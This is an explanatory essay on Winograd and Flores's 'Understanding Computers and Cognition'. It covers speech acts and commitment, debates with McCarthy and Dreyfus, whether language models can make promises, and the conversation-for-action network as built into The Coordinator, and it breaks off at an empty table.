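# Language as action and commitment in Winograd and Flores's "Understanding Computers and Cognition"

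## What do Winograd and Flores mean by saying that language is action?

In 1986 Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a book about computer design, much of it devoted to philosophy. Winograd was a computer scientist at Stanford University who worked on programs that handle English. Flores had run Chile's ministries of economics and finance under Salvador Allende between 1970 and 1973.

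Winograd and Flores argue that people act through language. By speaking, they ask, promise, appoint and apologise, and so change what others may expect of them. This challenges a view that most people in computing took for granted, that there is an objective world, that a neutral observer can describe it fully in symbols, and that language carries such descriptions from one person to another. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) call this attitude "rationalistic" in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*.

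In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, Winograd (1987) gives the example of a nurse who phones the hospital pharmacy, asks which drugs it has, and orders one for a patient. Winograd looks at the ordering and the talk before and after it, whereas someone who thinks in terms of information will look at the database of drugs and the rules for choosing among them.

### Austin and Searle

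The idea starts with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Philosophers had mostly treated utterances as statements that are true or false, but Austin pointed to some that are neither. When a registrar says "I pronounce you husband and wife" on the right occasion, the words marry the couple rather than report a marriage. If a passer-by said the same words, they would not be false, but nobody would be married. Austin called such utterances performatives. Promises are an everyday example. Interviewed for Le Monde's *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), Winograd said that the sentence "I will come tomorrow" changes the situation, since somebody may now stay at home and wait. The claim has limits. Winograd's own example was that he could create a promise with a sentence but could never eat his sandwich with one.

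John Searle, the American philosopher who systematized Austin's work, sorted utterances into five types by their illocutionary point, the kind of act the speaker performs in saying something. Winograd adopts Searle's definitions, which use the word "commit" only for assertives and commissives. The commitments given below for the other three types are inferred from how people ordinarily treat such acts.

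| Illocutionary point | What the speaker does | Everyday example | What the speaker then answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Puts something forward as true | "The last bus leaves at eleven." | That it does leave at eleven |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Could you water the plants?" | Wanting it done, and accepting it once the hearer has done it |
| Commissive | Takes on a future course of action | "I'll bring the wine." | Bringing it |
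| Declaration | Makes something so by saying it | "You're hired." | Having the authority, and treating the person as an employee from then on |
| Expressive | Expresses a state of mind about a situation | "Sorry I'm late." | Regretting it |

Commitments vary in strength. Saying "I think the last bus leaves at eleven" commits the speaker less than saying "The last bus leaves at eleven." Questions count as directives because they ask the hearer for a statement. Winograd and Flores rely most on directives and commissives, which they informally call requests and promises. A request concerns a future action by the hearer, and a promise concerns one by the speaker. A request and the promise that answers it open a "conversation for action", the sequence of moves by which two people agree on a job and complete it. Later moves include a report that the job is done, which is an assertive, and the requester's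 declaration that the result is satisfactory.

### What the hearer contributes

Wording alone does not settle which of the five acts a speaker has performed. In Winograd's example, "It's time for lunch" may be a statement or a request. A colleague glancing at the clock may be giving the time, while a ward sister who says it to a nurse still busy at a bedside may be telling the nurse to stop. Speaker and hearer tell the difference by their background, the practices and assumptions that both rely on without stating them. Promising needs no special words either. Flores and colleagues list "Okay", "You're the boss", a nod, and in some settings a silence that both sides recognise as ways to promise. When programmers adapted their office software to Italian, they learned to avoid the Italian word for "request", because only the government "requests" and other people "invite".

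If the background matters this much, the hearer helps make the act as well as receiving it. The psychologist Claire O'Malley, reviewing the book in *Book Reviews*, takes Winograd and Flores to mean that speaker and listener construct a speech act jointly, and that the listener takes on commitments too, including a standing one to talk things through when an exchange breaks down. Suppose a manager says "It would be nice to have those figures by Friday", meaning only a passing wish, and an employee takes it as a request and says "Fine". Winograd writes that the identity of an act is always open to differences of interpretation, and he expects people to sort out their differences in further conversation. That is a fair description of what happens in offices, but it gives no rule for who is bound in the meantime, when the employee may already have done the work.

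On Winograd's account, a speech act also takes effect only when speaker and hearer both know that the speaker has performed it, so an apology muttered too low to hear doesn't count as one. He holds this for all five illocutionary points. The claim is easy to accept for apologies and promises but much harder to accept for assertives. A man who says in an empty room that it is raining may be right, though nobody is there to rely on his word. Whether his remark still counts as a statement depends on how we define a statement.

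### Why even a statement is a commitment

Searle had already defined an assertive as a speech act that commits the speaker to the truth of what he says. Winograd and Flores treat commitment as basic. They write that even the ability to utter a "true statement" emerges from the potential for commitment, in a passage reproduced in *Creativity And Commitment*, a set of course notes from Rutgers University.

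One might defend this with the example of the nurse and the pharmacy. The pharmacist says that the drug is in stock, and the nurse sends a porter to fetch it. If the shelf turns out to be empty, the nurse can complain, and the pharmacist has to explain the mistake or put it right. Suppose instead that the pharmacist says the same words but accepts no question about how he knows, takes nothing back when someone shows him the empty shelf, and sees nothing wrong with that. The nurse would soon stop treating his sentences as statements and hear them as noises that sometimes happen to match what is on the shelf. People can get information from one another because speakers take responsibility for what they say. The transfer of information, which is the basic function of language in the rationalistic picture, therefore depends on commitment.

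This is a good argument that stating something is an act for which the speaker is responsible, which is a narrower conclusion than Winograd and Flores sometimes draw. It does not show that statements don't also represent the world. The pharmacist is responsible for the truth of a proposition about a shelf, and his commitment does not put the drug there. O'Malley similarly objects that, although few people would deny that language needs a shared understanding, at some point it has to refer to the world.

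Winograd's formulations vary in strength. In the 1987 article, he calls the contrast between acting and processing information a difference of focus, and grants that people often use language to describe their world. In the 1988 article, he, Flores and two others write that language is "not a system for representing the world". The argument from commitment supports the 1987 wording but does little to support the stronger 1988 wording.

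### The quarrel with speech-act theory

So far Winograd and Flores's account resembles Searle's, but they disagree with him about how to define an act. Philosophers had long explained the meaning of a statement by the conditions under which it is true. Searle did something similar for other acts. In his analysis of promising, the speaker must, among other things, refer to a future act of his own and intend to do it, and the hearer must prefer that he do it. According to O'Malley, Winograd and Flores complain that such work extends the old approach to meaning instead of rejecting it, because the theorist still states the conditions independently of any context. Searle's conditions also concern what is in the minds of speaker and hearer, whereas Winograd and Flores look for shared meaning in social practice.

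A request from the 1988 article, "Meet me tomorrow at two o'clock," illustrates the complaint. The speaker states the time but leaves to the background the place and everything else that would count as meeting, such as whether ten past two or a phone call would do. A theorist could add a clause allowing for reasonable delay, but each addition needs interpreting too. What is reasonable differs between a surgery and a café, and only people who know the practice can apply the clause.

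To explain why the list is never complete, Winograd and Flores turned to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and especially to the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who had developed the thought of his teacher Martin Heidegger. Gadamer uses "prejudice" literally, to mean a judgement made before the case comes up, rather than in the everyday sense of a bias that distorts judgement. He holds that nobody can understand anything without prejudices. Winograd and Flores quote him as saying that they "are simply conditions whereby we experience something". A person with no prior assumptions about meetings and colleagues would not recognise "Meet me tomorrow" as a request.

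Gadamer gives Winograd and Flores a reason, which Austin and Searle could not, to think that the background can't be written down in full. Without him, the background might be a long but finite set of facts that a theorist could add to Searle's conditions. But if every interpreter relies on assumptions, the theorist does too, and has no neutral position from which to list them all. Winograd and Flores conclude that our implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit". Gadamer also lets them describe understanding in the vocabulary of speech acts. Another passage from the Rutgers notes describes understanding someone as "a commitment to carry out a dialog" within the horizons of both parties. "Horizon" is Gadamer's word for what a person can see given his assumptions.

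That conclusion does not quite follow from Gadamer. People need assumptions to understand, but this does not mean that a given assumption cannot be put into words, and when people misunderstand each other they do put their assumptions into words, one at a time. O'Malley could not tell whether Winograd and Flores meant that a complete list is logically impossible or only that nobody will ever finish one. The practical claim is probably enough for someone designing an office tool, but their case against literal meaning and against computers that understand language needs a stronger one.

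Winograd and Flores keep some conditions that hold regardless of context. They keep Searle's five points, and Flores and colleagues call requesting and promising "universal with respect to time and culture". Defining a promise as an offer or an agreement to perform some future action also states a condition of promising without mentioning context. The most consistent reading is that the kinds of act are fixed, while which of them a speaker has performed and what would fulfil it depend on the background.

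Winograd and Flores support their claim of universality with one decent argument and one anecdote. They argue that people who arrange to meet must know afterwards whether it is worth turning up, so every community needs recognisable ways of agreeing and refusing. The anecdote is the saying that the Japanese never decline a request. They reply that Japanese speakers must then decline in some other form, but this follows from their argument and adds no evidence for it.

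Their break with the philosophy they criticise is therefore partial, and they seem to have known it. The Finnish philosopher Juha Himanka, in *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista*, points to a footnote in which they explain that they considered the name "analytic tradition" for what they oppose, but chose "rationalistic" to avoid existing disputes between philosophers. Austin, on whose work they build, belonged to the analytic tradition.

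### Where the idea came from

Flores worked in politics before he turned to language. After the coup of 1973, the new government imprisoned him for three years. Himanka writes that in prison Flores read smuggled books by Heidegger and the biologist Humberto Maturana. Before the coup, Flores had failed to convince Allende that General Pinochet was dangerous, and Himanka conjectures that this failure led to his later concern with communication.

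*An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) gives Winograd's account of what came next. The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International took up the case, Chile made a job abroad a condition of release, and two Stanford professors created a research post for Flores in the computer science department. Winograd, who taught there, first heard of Flores when a Chilean scientist, Francisco Varela, asked about him at a meeting. Flores handed Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and they began a paper together, which grew into a monograph and then into the book. Winograd told Le Monde that he had until then considered language mainly as a formal system, and that Flores, who knew from political life how language is tied to action, changed his mind.

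Flores soon left Stanford for a doctorate at Berkeley. Winograd sat on his committee, though he says Flores was clearly the one leading. Winograd gives no date for the dissertation in the interview. In his 1987 article, he credits the conversation for action to a work by Flores alone, which is probably the dissertation, and to a paper by Flores and Juan Ludlow. He dates both to 1981.

The paper with Ludlow, "Doing and Speaking in the Office", is in fact a year older. It appears in the proceedings, copyrighted 1980, of a June 1980 meeting in Austria on decision support systems, which are computer systems meant to help managers decide. The editors' summary shows that the paper already applied Searle's five points to office work. According to Fick and Sprague (1980), in *Decision Support Systems*, Flores argued that students of decision making had focused too much on the choice between alternatives,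 when speech acts of all five types drive decisions. On this view, an information system that doesn't accommodate all five may well fail in use.

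## How can meaning depend on shared practice, and can a computer take part?

Winograd and Flores illustrate their case against literal meaning with an exchange about a refrigerator. Someone asks whether there is any water in it, and a companion says yes. When the first person looks and can't find any, the companion explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

Both people know the word "water", and an eggplant does contain some, but the answer is still wrong for somebody who wants a drink. The website Meaningness retells the story with the same words but different purposes. In a biochemistry laboratory, a researcher storing a reagent that traces of water would spoil needs to know about the eggplant, as do two people lost in the desert who find an abandoned shack with an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator. In another version, the companion says yes because there is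 lemonade and supposes that will do.

Even if "water" has two senses, the chemical and the drink, and the companion picked the wrong one, the second sense needs dividing too. A guest who asks for water does not usually mean ice cubes, the puddle under the salad drawer or a bottle with a flatmate's name on it, but after a day in the desert he would accept any of them. A theorist could list such cases, but somebody would still have to judge whether the guest was thirsty enough, just as somebody has to judge what counts as a reasonable delay for a meeting.

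A better defense of literal meaning is that the companion's "yes" was true but unhelpful. The philosopher Paul Grice explained many such cases by distinguishing what a sentence means from what a cooperative speaker should say. Meaningness partly grants the point, calling the answer "maybe not false, exactly, but definitely wrong". If Grice is right, the refrigerator story is about how to answer questions well and does not count against literal meaning.

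### Searle's cat

To meet this reply, Winograd and Flores need cases in which truth itself depends on the background. Searle had already supplied some in his article "Literal Meaning" (1978). He takes the sentence "The cat is on the mat" and imagines the cat and the mat floating in outer space, touching just as they would on a floor. Without gravity, neither is on top, so it is unclear whether the sentence is true. We can say what would make it true only if we assume that things have weight, and no word in the sentence expresses that assumption. Searle argues that adding a clause about gravity to the definition would not solve the problem, because other assumptions could still fail, they have no definite number, and each new clause would bring in more.

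Meaningness credits this article with refuting the idea that objective literal meanings lie beneath our interpretations. Searle drew the milder conclusion that sentences do have literal meanings, but only relative to a background. Where the background hardly varies, as with sentences about cats on floors, the qualification makes no practical difference. According to O'Malley, Winograd and Flores say that we can judge few statements true or false without appealing to something unstated. Searle could have agreed with that, but they differ from him in deriving meaning from social practice.

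### What keeps meaning steady

Even if words and facts do not settle what an utterance means, people mostly understand one another. Winograd and Flores attribute this to habit and to repairing misunderstandings. As O'Malley summarises them, language can work without any objective criterion of meaning as long as breakdowns, the interruptions that make people notice what they had taken for granted, are infrequent and speaker and listener are ready to talk when one occurs. For example, once the thirsty guest explains that he meant water to drink, his companion won't mention the eggplant the next time he asks.

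Breakdowns also produce new vocabulary. Winograd imagines a hospital that records each patient's diet as one of a fixed set of choices, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". Doctors then start limiting cholesterol within the existing diets. The staff can add "no-salt low-cholesterol" and "diabetic low-cholesterol" to the list, but when somebody wants high potassium as well, the list becomes unmanageable. They need to think of a diet as a combination of separate restrictions. The form's designer could not have foreseen this need, because it arose from later work.

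Winograd takes two cases from Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with respiratory problems. In one, a doctor and two nurses disagreed about "P1", one of the ward's measures of lung obstruction. The doctor said that the air in the lungs counts, not the sounds. One nurse replied that the chief physician obviously had a different opinion. The other said that children vary, so P1 does not mean the same for every child. Kaasbøll suggests that the three were negotiating the term's meaning, and that the argument was also part of a power struggle between doctors and nurses.

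The staff were evidently using P1 without a definition that all of them accepted, as one would expect from the theory. But the case also raises a problem for the theory, because agreement can settle what the staff mean by P1 without making it a good measure of obstruction. The doctor's reason for his reading of P1 was that air is a better guide to a child's condition than noise. If everyone on the ward had agreed to go by the sounds, they would all have used P1 in the same way, but they might still have overlooked a child who was struggling to breathe.

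The other case concerns the cards that listed each patient's medicines. Researchers noticed that some medicines were missing from a boy's card and asked the nurse treating him about the mistakes. She told them that the staff knew he was going to have the medicines anyway. Somebody had erased them only because he had been in intensive care for some days. Taken literally, the card meant that he was to have nothing, but the people who used it understood it correctly. Winograd points out that a database would have made no difference, since the meaning of an entry depends on the people who make it and look it up.

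He is right that the card alone was not enough. But the nurse explained the convention in a couple of sentences, and a programmer could have written it as a rule that after intensive care, a blank means the earlier prescription still stands. Leaving the convention unwritten was also risky, since a relief nurse who didn't know it could have left a child without his drugs. So the example is a good reason to ask nurses how they use their cards before replacing the cards, but a weaker reason to think that their knowledge could never go into a program.

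### Can anyone write the background down?

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and wanted to build it on formal logic, thought that someone eventually could. In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) replied in a few tart paragraphs, complaining that Winograd had not bothered to present the attack McCarthy was supposed to answer. He had read the book, though, and "especially" liked the question about the water. He admitted that some of the book's examples were problems for the formal methods used so far, and he proposed extending those methods.

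One extension was non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if given more information that counts against it. It might assume that anyone who asks about water is thirsty, then drop the assumption when told about the reagent. The other was a formal treatment of contexts, which McCarthy had only recently begun to work on. In the notation he later used, ist(*c*, *p*) means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. If *p* is "There is water in the refrigerator", a program can represent *p* as false in the context of a guest wanting a drink and true in the context of storing a reagent, without contradiction.

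This neatly records that the answer varies, but it doesn't tell the program which context it is in or what belongs to that context, which were the hard parts of the original problem. Hirst, a computational linguist, made a related objection in a 1997 talk. He said that McCarthy and his colleague Saša Buvač never define "context", but assume that contexts are something like containers, which a reasoner can enter, leave and put inside one another. Hirst thought that context could not be formalised in this way, though he had no general objection to formalising abstract things.

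The history of the field up to then supported the sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tells it in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* (1998). In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a translation program could know that "pen" in "The box was in the pen" means a child's playpen. He thought that human readers rely on a huge store of facts, such as the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Dreyfus replied that context decides which facts matter. If someone whispered the sentence in a James Bond film, it might well be about a writing pen. Around 1970 researchers began to program one small context at a time. Winograd's SHRDLU conversed about toy blocks on a table, Roger Schank wrote "scripts" for restaurants, and Marvin Minsky proposed "frames" for occasions such as birthday parties. But a program with many scripts needed a way to choose among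 them, and that seemed to require a description of everyday life as a whole.

O'Malley had asked whether Winograd and Flores thought such a description logically impossible or just endless. Dreyfus gives the stronger answer, because he thinks the background consists of social skills, not beliefs. People know how close to stand to a colleague without holding any belief about the distance. Writing out this know-how as beliefs, without appealing to the skills themselves, is "a task one cannot even begin".

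Even if Dreyfus is right, he has shown only that nobody can put the background into sentences. That would keep computers from taking part only if programmers had no other way to give them the background. Most people who ride a bicycle learned to balance without being able to describe how they do it. Dreyfus conceded that talking to computers in ordinary language was not impossible in principle, only doubtful with the techniques of the day.

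O'Malley also complains that Winograd and Flores caricature AI research on language by attributing to it a naive theory in which words simply correspond to things. McCarthy's reply partly supports her, since he was the best-known champion of logic and was working on the problem of context. *Context fixing semantics for instructable robots*, a paper on giving robots instructions in English, also suggests that the two camps were not so far apart. It cites the book as a convincing appeal to context but adds that such appeals are not new. It makes the "strong semantic claim" that words in general have no determinate meaning until someone uses them on a particular occasion. Still, Winograd had grounds for his criticism, because he had written SHRDLU and knew that it could deal only with the objects, properties and relations he had given it.

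A more serious gap is that the book says where meaning comes from but offers no theory of what particular sentences mean. Mott's *Towards a Winograd/Flores Semantics* (1995) attempts to supply one. Mott set aside reference, the relation between words and the things they stand for, and tried to base meaning directly on coordination and consensus within a linguistic community. He took no view on whether the known difficulties with reference could be overcome. A semantics of this kind has to explain how people understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, such as "There is a violin in the third dishwasher." No community has reached a consensus about that sentence. The traditional theory can easily explain how hearers understand it, because they know what the words refer to and how to combine them. A semantics based on consensus also has to explain how a whole community can agree and be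 wrong, as the imaginary ward was about P1.

### Machines that handle language

Winograd and Flores concluded that a program responds only to what its programmer anticipated, and they called this limitation "blindness". Their example, which *Creativity And Commitment* reproduces, is DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "I am swallowing poison," it would ask how long the user had been swallowing poison. They thought that SHRDLU was blind in the same way despite its ability to reason, and that more powerful deduction would not help. They thought learning would not help either if it meant adjusting numerical weights within a structure that a programmer had fixed.

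Winograd and Flores were therefore pessimistic about conversing with machines. Dreyfus quotes Winograd as writing in 1984 that programs that came close to fully mimicking human understanding were impossible "at present – and conceivably forever". The book suggests that people might do better to learn a formal language than to find out by trial which English sentences a computer could handle. As late as 1998, Dreyfus expected that we might have to write our cheques in machine-readable script.

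These predictions were wrong. Large language models converse, translate and follow instructions in ordinary language, on almost any subject. A current model asked about water in the refrigerator will answer as if the questioner is thirsty, and will change its answer when told about the reagent. It will tell a user who is swallowing poison to call for help. It acquired these abilities largely through the adjustment of weights, the method that Winograd and Flores dismissed. The Rutgers course notes follow the book's objections to learning with the question "what about more recent learning approaches?" The success of those approaches shows that the objections did not hold.

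Part of the argument holds even though the prediction failed. Nobody succeeded in listing the contexts of everyday life, and language models got this far without McCarthy's formal contexts. They learned from an enormous record of people using language, which is roughly where Winograd and Flores located meaning. Winograd and Flores were wrong to infer that a machine could not acquire a background because a programmer could not write it down.

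Repairing misunderstandings doesn't seem to be limited to humans either. Rapaport's *What Did You Mean by That?* addresses the worry that if the meaning of each word depends on all the others, no two people can understand each other. He answers that they can negotiate meanings as they go, and he makes this part of a theory of how computers can think. Language models already do something similar when they ask what a user meant or correct an earlier reading. Winograd and Flores would ask whether a model is committed to resolving the misunderstanding, which we can't tell from its skill with words.

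### Answering for what one says

The book's best-known claim about machines, made in a passage on responsibility, is that "a computer can never enter into a commitment." Winograd and Flores allow that it can be "a medium in which the commitments of its designers are conveyed," but they say it can never take part in human discourse. On their view, people treat one another as responsible beings, and a computer is not one.

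McCarthy (1990) again took the opposite side, proposing in *Elephant 2000* a programming language whose inputs and outputs are speech acts, such as questions, answers, offers, acceptances, requests and promises. Whether a program is correct depends partly on whether it performs these acts properly, for example by giving truthful and responsive answers and keeping its promises. If an airline's reservation program confirms a seat on Tuesday's flight, and on Tuesday the system turns the passenger away for no good reason, the program contains an error, even if every line of it ran as the programmer intended.

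McCarthy's proposal gives "the program made a promise" a clear and useful sense, which anyone can test without looking for a mind. But when the program breaks its promise, the passenger complains to the airline, the airline pays for a hotel, and a programmer corrects the code. Nobody expects the program to be ashamed or to make amends. It is defective, but it hasn't wronged the passenger as a person who broke a promise would have. Elephant 2000 therefore shows how to build a very dependable medium for other people's promises, and Winograd and Flores had already said that a computer could be such a medium. Ride-sharing apps work similarly. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), which restates the book's view that a promise "is not a piece of information", uses them as an example of a request for a lift being met with a promise that the driver is coming. The app carries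 both the request and the promise, but a passenger left on the kerb blames the driver or the company.

Language models fit this description less well. The designer of a reservation program decides which promises it can issue, but nobody decides in advance on most of the sentences a chatbot produces. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him damages. The chatbot was not conveying anyone's intention, since no employee had meant to offer that discount, but the airline was still responsible for its words because it had provided the chatbot to its customers.

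Statements raise the same difficulty, because Winograd and Flores hold that they too depend on commitment. Unlike the pharmacist who would not answer for his words, a language model takes questions about its claims, gives reasons, and withdraws claims that turn out to be false. It behaves like a responsible speaker but loses nothing if it misleads someone. People can still learn true things from it by finding out when it is reliable, as they do with a thermometer, whether or not they call its sentences statements.

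Winograd has recently emphasized concern for others. According to the newsletter Sendfull, he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's line that "computers don't give a damn" in a public discussion and in his 2024 article "Machines of Caring Grace", and he was preparing a talk that would revisit the book's argument given the success of language models. The line is a good reason not to mistake fluency for concern, but it is incomplete as an argument that machines cannot commit themselves, because companies have no feelings and still make binding promises. A company has a lasting identity, property to pay damages from, and people who can act on its behalf, none of which a chatbot has in its own right. A company's promises may bind only because the people behind them do give a damn, but in that case a machine's promises could bind in the same way, as those of Air Canada's chatbot did.

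The word "never" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. If commitments rest on social practice, who can make them depends partly on whom a community holds to account, and communities have changed their minds about that before. Winograd told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that what machines take over depends on what people let them take over. Whether machines can make promises might also depend on what people allow. To hold a machine to a promise, a community would have to find something the machine could lose by breaking it.

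## How does a conversation for action work, step by step?

Winograd and Flores draw the conversation for action as a state-transition network, a diagram that programmers use for anything that moves between a fixed number of states, such as a lift or a ticket machine. Circles stand for the states of the conversation, and arrows for the speech acts that move it from one state to another. A makes the request, and B receives it. The table lists the arrows, with the state numbers that Winograd uses when he explains the diagram.

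| State | Speaker | Permitted act | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Makes a request | 2 |
| 2 (requested) | B | Promises | 3 |
| 2 | B | Makes a counter-offer | Counter-offer |
| 2 | B | Declines | Declined or withdrawn |
| 2 | A | Withdraws the request | Declined or withdrawn |
| Counter-offer | A | Accepts it | 3 |
| Counter-offer | A | Makes another counter-offer | 2 |
| Counter-offer | A or B | A rejects it, or B withdraws it | Declined or withdrawn |
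| 3 (promised) | B | Reports completion | 4 |
| 3 | B | Cancels the promise | 7 |
| 3 | A | Cancels the request | 9 |
| 4 (reported complete) | A | Declares satisfaction | 5 |
| 4 | A | Declines the report | 3 |
| 4 | A | Cancels the request | 9 |

The main path runs through states 2, 3, 4 and 5: A asks, B promises, B reports that the job is done, and A declares it satisfactory. Bargaining can continue indefinitely, because a counter-offer from B followed by one from A returns the conversation to state 2. Every round offers the same choices, since only the current state determines what each person may do next. Each act can have any content, so a counter-offer can name any date, price or standard of work. A similar network covers conversations that open with an offer.

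Winograd writes that either party may propose new conditions in any state, but the diagram shows counter-offers only before the promise. Once B has promised, the two parties can change the terms only by cancelling and starting again, or by talking outside the network.

### A report for Thursday's meeting

Flores and colleagues mention a request for a financial report that is crucial to a meeting on Thursday. Its conditions of satisfaction, meaning what B must do for A to accept that the request has been met, include delivering the report before the meeting. The people and other details in the three versions below are illustrative.

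On Monday Ruth asks Daniel for the quarter's figures (state 2). Daniel says he will prepare them (state 3). On Wednesday he sends Ruth the report and tells her it is finished (state 4). She writes back that it is just what she needed (state 5).

Suppose that the overseas branch won't close its books until Friday. Daniel offers a report that leaves the branch out, which is a counter-offer, and Ruth accepts (3). On Wednesday he reports that he has finished (4), but Ruth sees that he has combined the figures for the company's two divisions. She needs them separated because the meeting is about whether to close one of the divisions, so she declines the report, which returns the conversation to state 3. Daniel separates the figures and reports again (4), and Ruth declares herself satisfied (5).

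Ruth had never mentioned the divisions. She assumed anyone who knew what the meeting was about would separate them, while Daniel believed he had done what she asked. Winograd expects such disagreements because he thinks conditions of satisfaction depend on how each party interprets the request. In the network, the decision is still Ruth's. If she keeps finding fault, Daniel can report completion again or cancel his promise. If he cancels, the conversation ends in state 7, as it would if he had never started work.

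In the last version, Daniel promises on Monday, but on Wednesday the accounting system breaks down and he tells Ruth that he can't produce the report (7). She goes into the meeting with last quarter's figures. If the directors had called the meeting off instead, Ruth would have cancelled the request herself (9).

### Completion without satisfaction

The conversation is complete in states 5, 7 and 9 and in the declined or withdrawn state. In each, both people recognise that neither is waiting for the other to do anything more. State 5 is the only one in which A has also declared the request satisfied.

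Completion is useful even when the requester doesn't get what they asked for. If Daniel declines on Monday, Ruth has three days to find the figures elsewhere. If he says neither yes nor no, the conversation stays in state 2, and she doesn't know whether to look. Flores and colleagues say the answer must come soon enough for the requester to get the report, or a substitute, another way.

State 5 means that A has accepted the work, whether or not it was good. If Ruth discovers on Friday that a figure was wrong, she has to make a new request, because no arrow leads back from state 5. An excellent report still leaves the conversation open in state 4 if she has not yet acknowledged it.

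### What the network leaves out

Winograd says that the diagram does not model anyone's mental state. If Daniel says yes on Monday without meaning to write the report, the conversation still moves to state 3, and Ruth can still hold him to his promise. In this respect the network differs from Searle's account, whose conditions for promising include the speaker's intention.

The work itself is also outside the network. Every arrow stands for something A or B says, or a silence that both understand as saying it. Daniel may spend two days on the accounts, but the network contains only his promise at the beginning and his report at the end.

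The network also doesn't specify what people ought to do or what happens as a result of what they do. For example, it shows when Daniel commits himself, but not what he owes Ruth if he breaks his promise. Breaking a promise is just one way of completing a conversation. Winograd calls this act "reneging" in the conference version of his article, which reprints the diagram from the book, but "cancelling" in the journal version. The milder word fits the network, which doesn't include judgements about what people do.

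Time is missing too. If Thursday arrives and Daniel has said nothing since Monday, the conversation is still in state 3.

### Silent moves

People make many of these moves without words. The declaration "You're hired" creates a recurring request to come to work each working day, so a manager does not have to ask the staff every evening. People notice this request only when somebody stays at home.

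On the Norwegian ward that Kaasbøll studied, a doctor requests a medicine by writing it on a form. The nurse accepts by not refusing, and reports completion by entering the dose on a chart. When the doctor reviews the records on the next visit and raises no objection, that counts as declaring satisfaction. The two may complete all these steps without speaking.

This works on a ward because everyone there has been trained to read the forms. Elsewhere, silence is harder to interpret. If Ruth doesn't answer Daniel's report, he may assume she is satisfied when she hasn't opened it. Winograd writes that people may take satisfaction for granted once "some amount of time" has passed without a complaint, but that amount can't be specified in the network.

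Spoken moves can also be unclear. The blog post *Dialogue and Action* adapts the network for writing scripts. In it, Boris answers a request for mugs by saying that his phone is ringing and he will get them in a second. This could be an offer or a polite refusal.

### The conversations around a request

Much of what people say at work is neither a request nor a promise, so Winograd adds other kinds of conversation. He distinguishes them by mood and admits there is no sharp line between them.

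In a conversation for clarification, people deal with doubts about the conditions of satisfaction. A nurse told to give a patient a drug might ask what dosage to give or whether to wait for the morning round. If Daniel had asked Ruth on Monday how she wanted the divisions shown, she would not have had to decline his report on Wednesday. Nobody can ask about everything, so people stop when they think they understand each other well enough to go ahead.

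In a conversation for possibilities, people explore what they might do. Many meetings are conversations of this kind, and Winograd considers them failures if they lead to no action. Doctors' rounds are a routine example. The team visits each patient, and the discussion leads to requests for particular treatments.

Conversations for orientation build the background that later requests depend on. They include meetings for new staff, gossip, and the stories that medical workers tell over coffee. Ruth could leave so much unsaid on Monday because she and Daniel had presumably talked about the company before.

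Kaasbøll's study suggests how much of this talk an analyst could miss. Each day the nurse who had given out the medicines went through her papers with the other nurses, patient by patient. On one fairly quiet day this took almost four hours, of which at most thirty minutes was effective paperwork. Most of the delay came from interruptions and from waiting for papers that others were using. Even in those thirty minutes, the nurses spent only a small part of the time updating and comparing records. They spent the rest on small conversations that the records prompted, such as reminding the nurse of a forgotten test or finding out why a medicine had not arrived.

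Winograd treats the review as a routine way of generating conversations for possibilities, and warns that automating it could remove the occasion for them. The figures come from one day on one ward, but they are a good reason to find out what people talk about during a tedious job before getting rid of it. They also show the limits of the network for guiding design, since a designer who looked only for requests and promises would have found the orders for medicines and missed much of what the nurses were doing.

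### How The Coordinator used the network

Flores's company, Action Technologies, built the network into The Coordinator, a message system for IBM personal computers that was on sale by 1987. To open a conversation, users chose a request, an offer or a conversation for possibilities, whereas ordinary electronic mail had a single command for writing a message. The Coordinator had no separate command for clarification or orientation.

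Ruth would choose "Request" to ask for the report. The program would prompt her for the recipient, anyone who should receive a copy, a heading, and a "domain" (a label for grouping related conversations). It would then display "What is your request?" and let her type whatever she liked.

Three optional dates followed the text and supplied the missing element of time. The "respond-by" date was the deadline for an answer, and the "complete-by" date was the deadline for the work. Ruth might set the first for Monday evening and the second for Thursday morning. The "alert" date was a private reminder. According to Flores and colleagues, experienced users almost always filled in at least one of the three dates.

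When Daniel chose "Answer", the program offered him replies based on the state of the conversation. On receiving a request, he could promise, make a counter-offer or decline. If he had already done the work, he could report completion straight away, and the program would treat the promise as implicit. Once he had promised, "Decline" disappeared from the menu, and he could report completion, cancel, or cancel and make a new promise. The last choice let him change the terms after promising, an option the diagram lacks.

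Other replies left the state unchanged. Daniel could acknowledge the request, send an interim report or write a free-form message. He could also "commit to commit", which meant promising to say by a certain date whether he would promise.

Each reply came with ready-made text, such as "I promise to do as you request", which the user could alter or replace. Flores and colleagues report that a surprising number of messages needed nothing beyond this text. They give no figures, and Flores's company sold the program.

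The program could also list open conversations according to who owed the next move. "Missing my response" showed conversations in which other people were waiting for the user's answer, and "My promises/offers" showed what the user had promised or offered to do. If Daniel offers to prepare a forecast, the conversation belongs in Ruth's first list because she owes him an answer, but not in her second, because she hasn't promised him anything. The program hid completed conversations unless the user asked to see them.

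Action Technologies first applied for a patent on the method in 1985. Its 1993 patent, *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, explains how the program kept track of these obligations. For each conversation, the program stored up to four dates: when each party's next response was due, when the requester wanted the job done, and when the promiser had agreed to have it done. In the patent's example, Alex asks Robin to prepare a budget by 1 October.

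| Move | Response due | Date Alex wants | Date Robin offers or promises |
|---|---|---|---|
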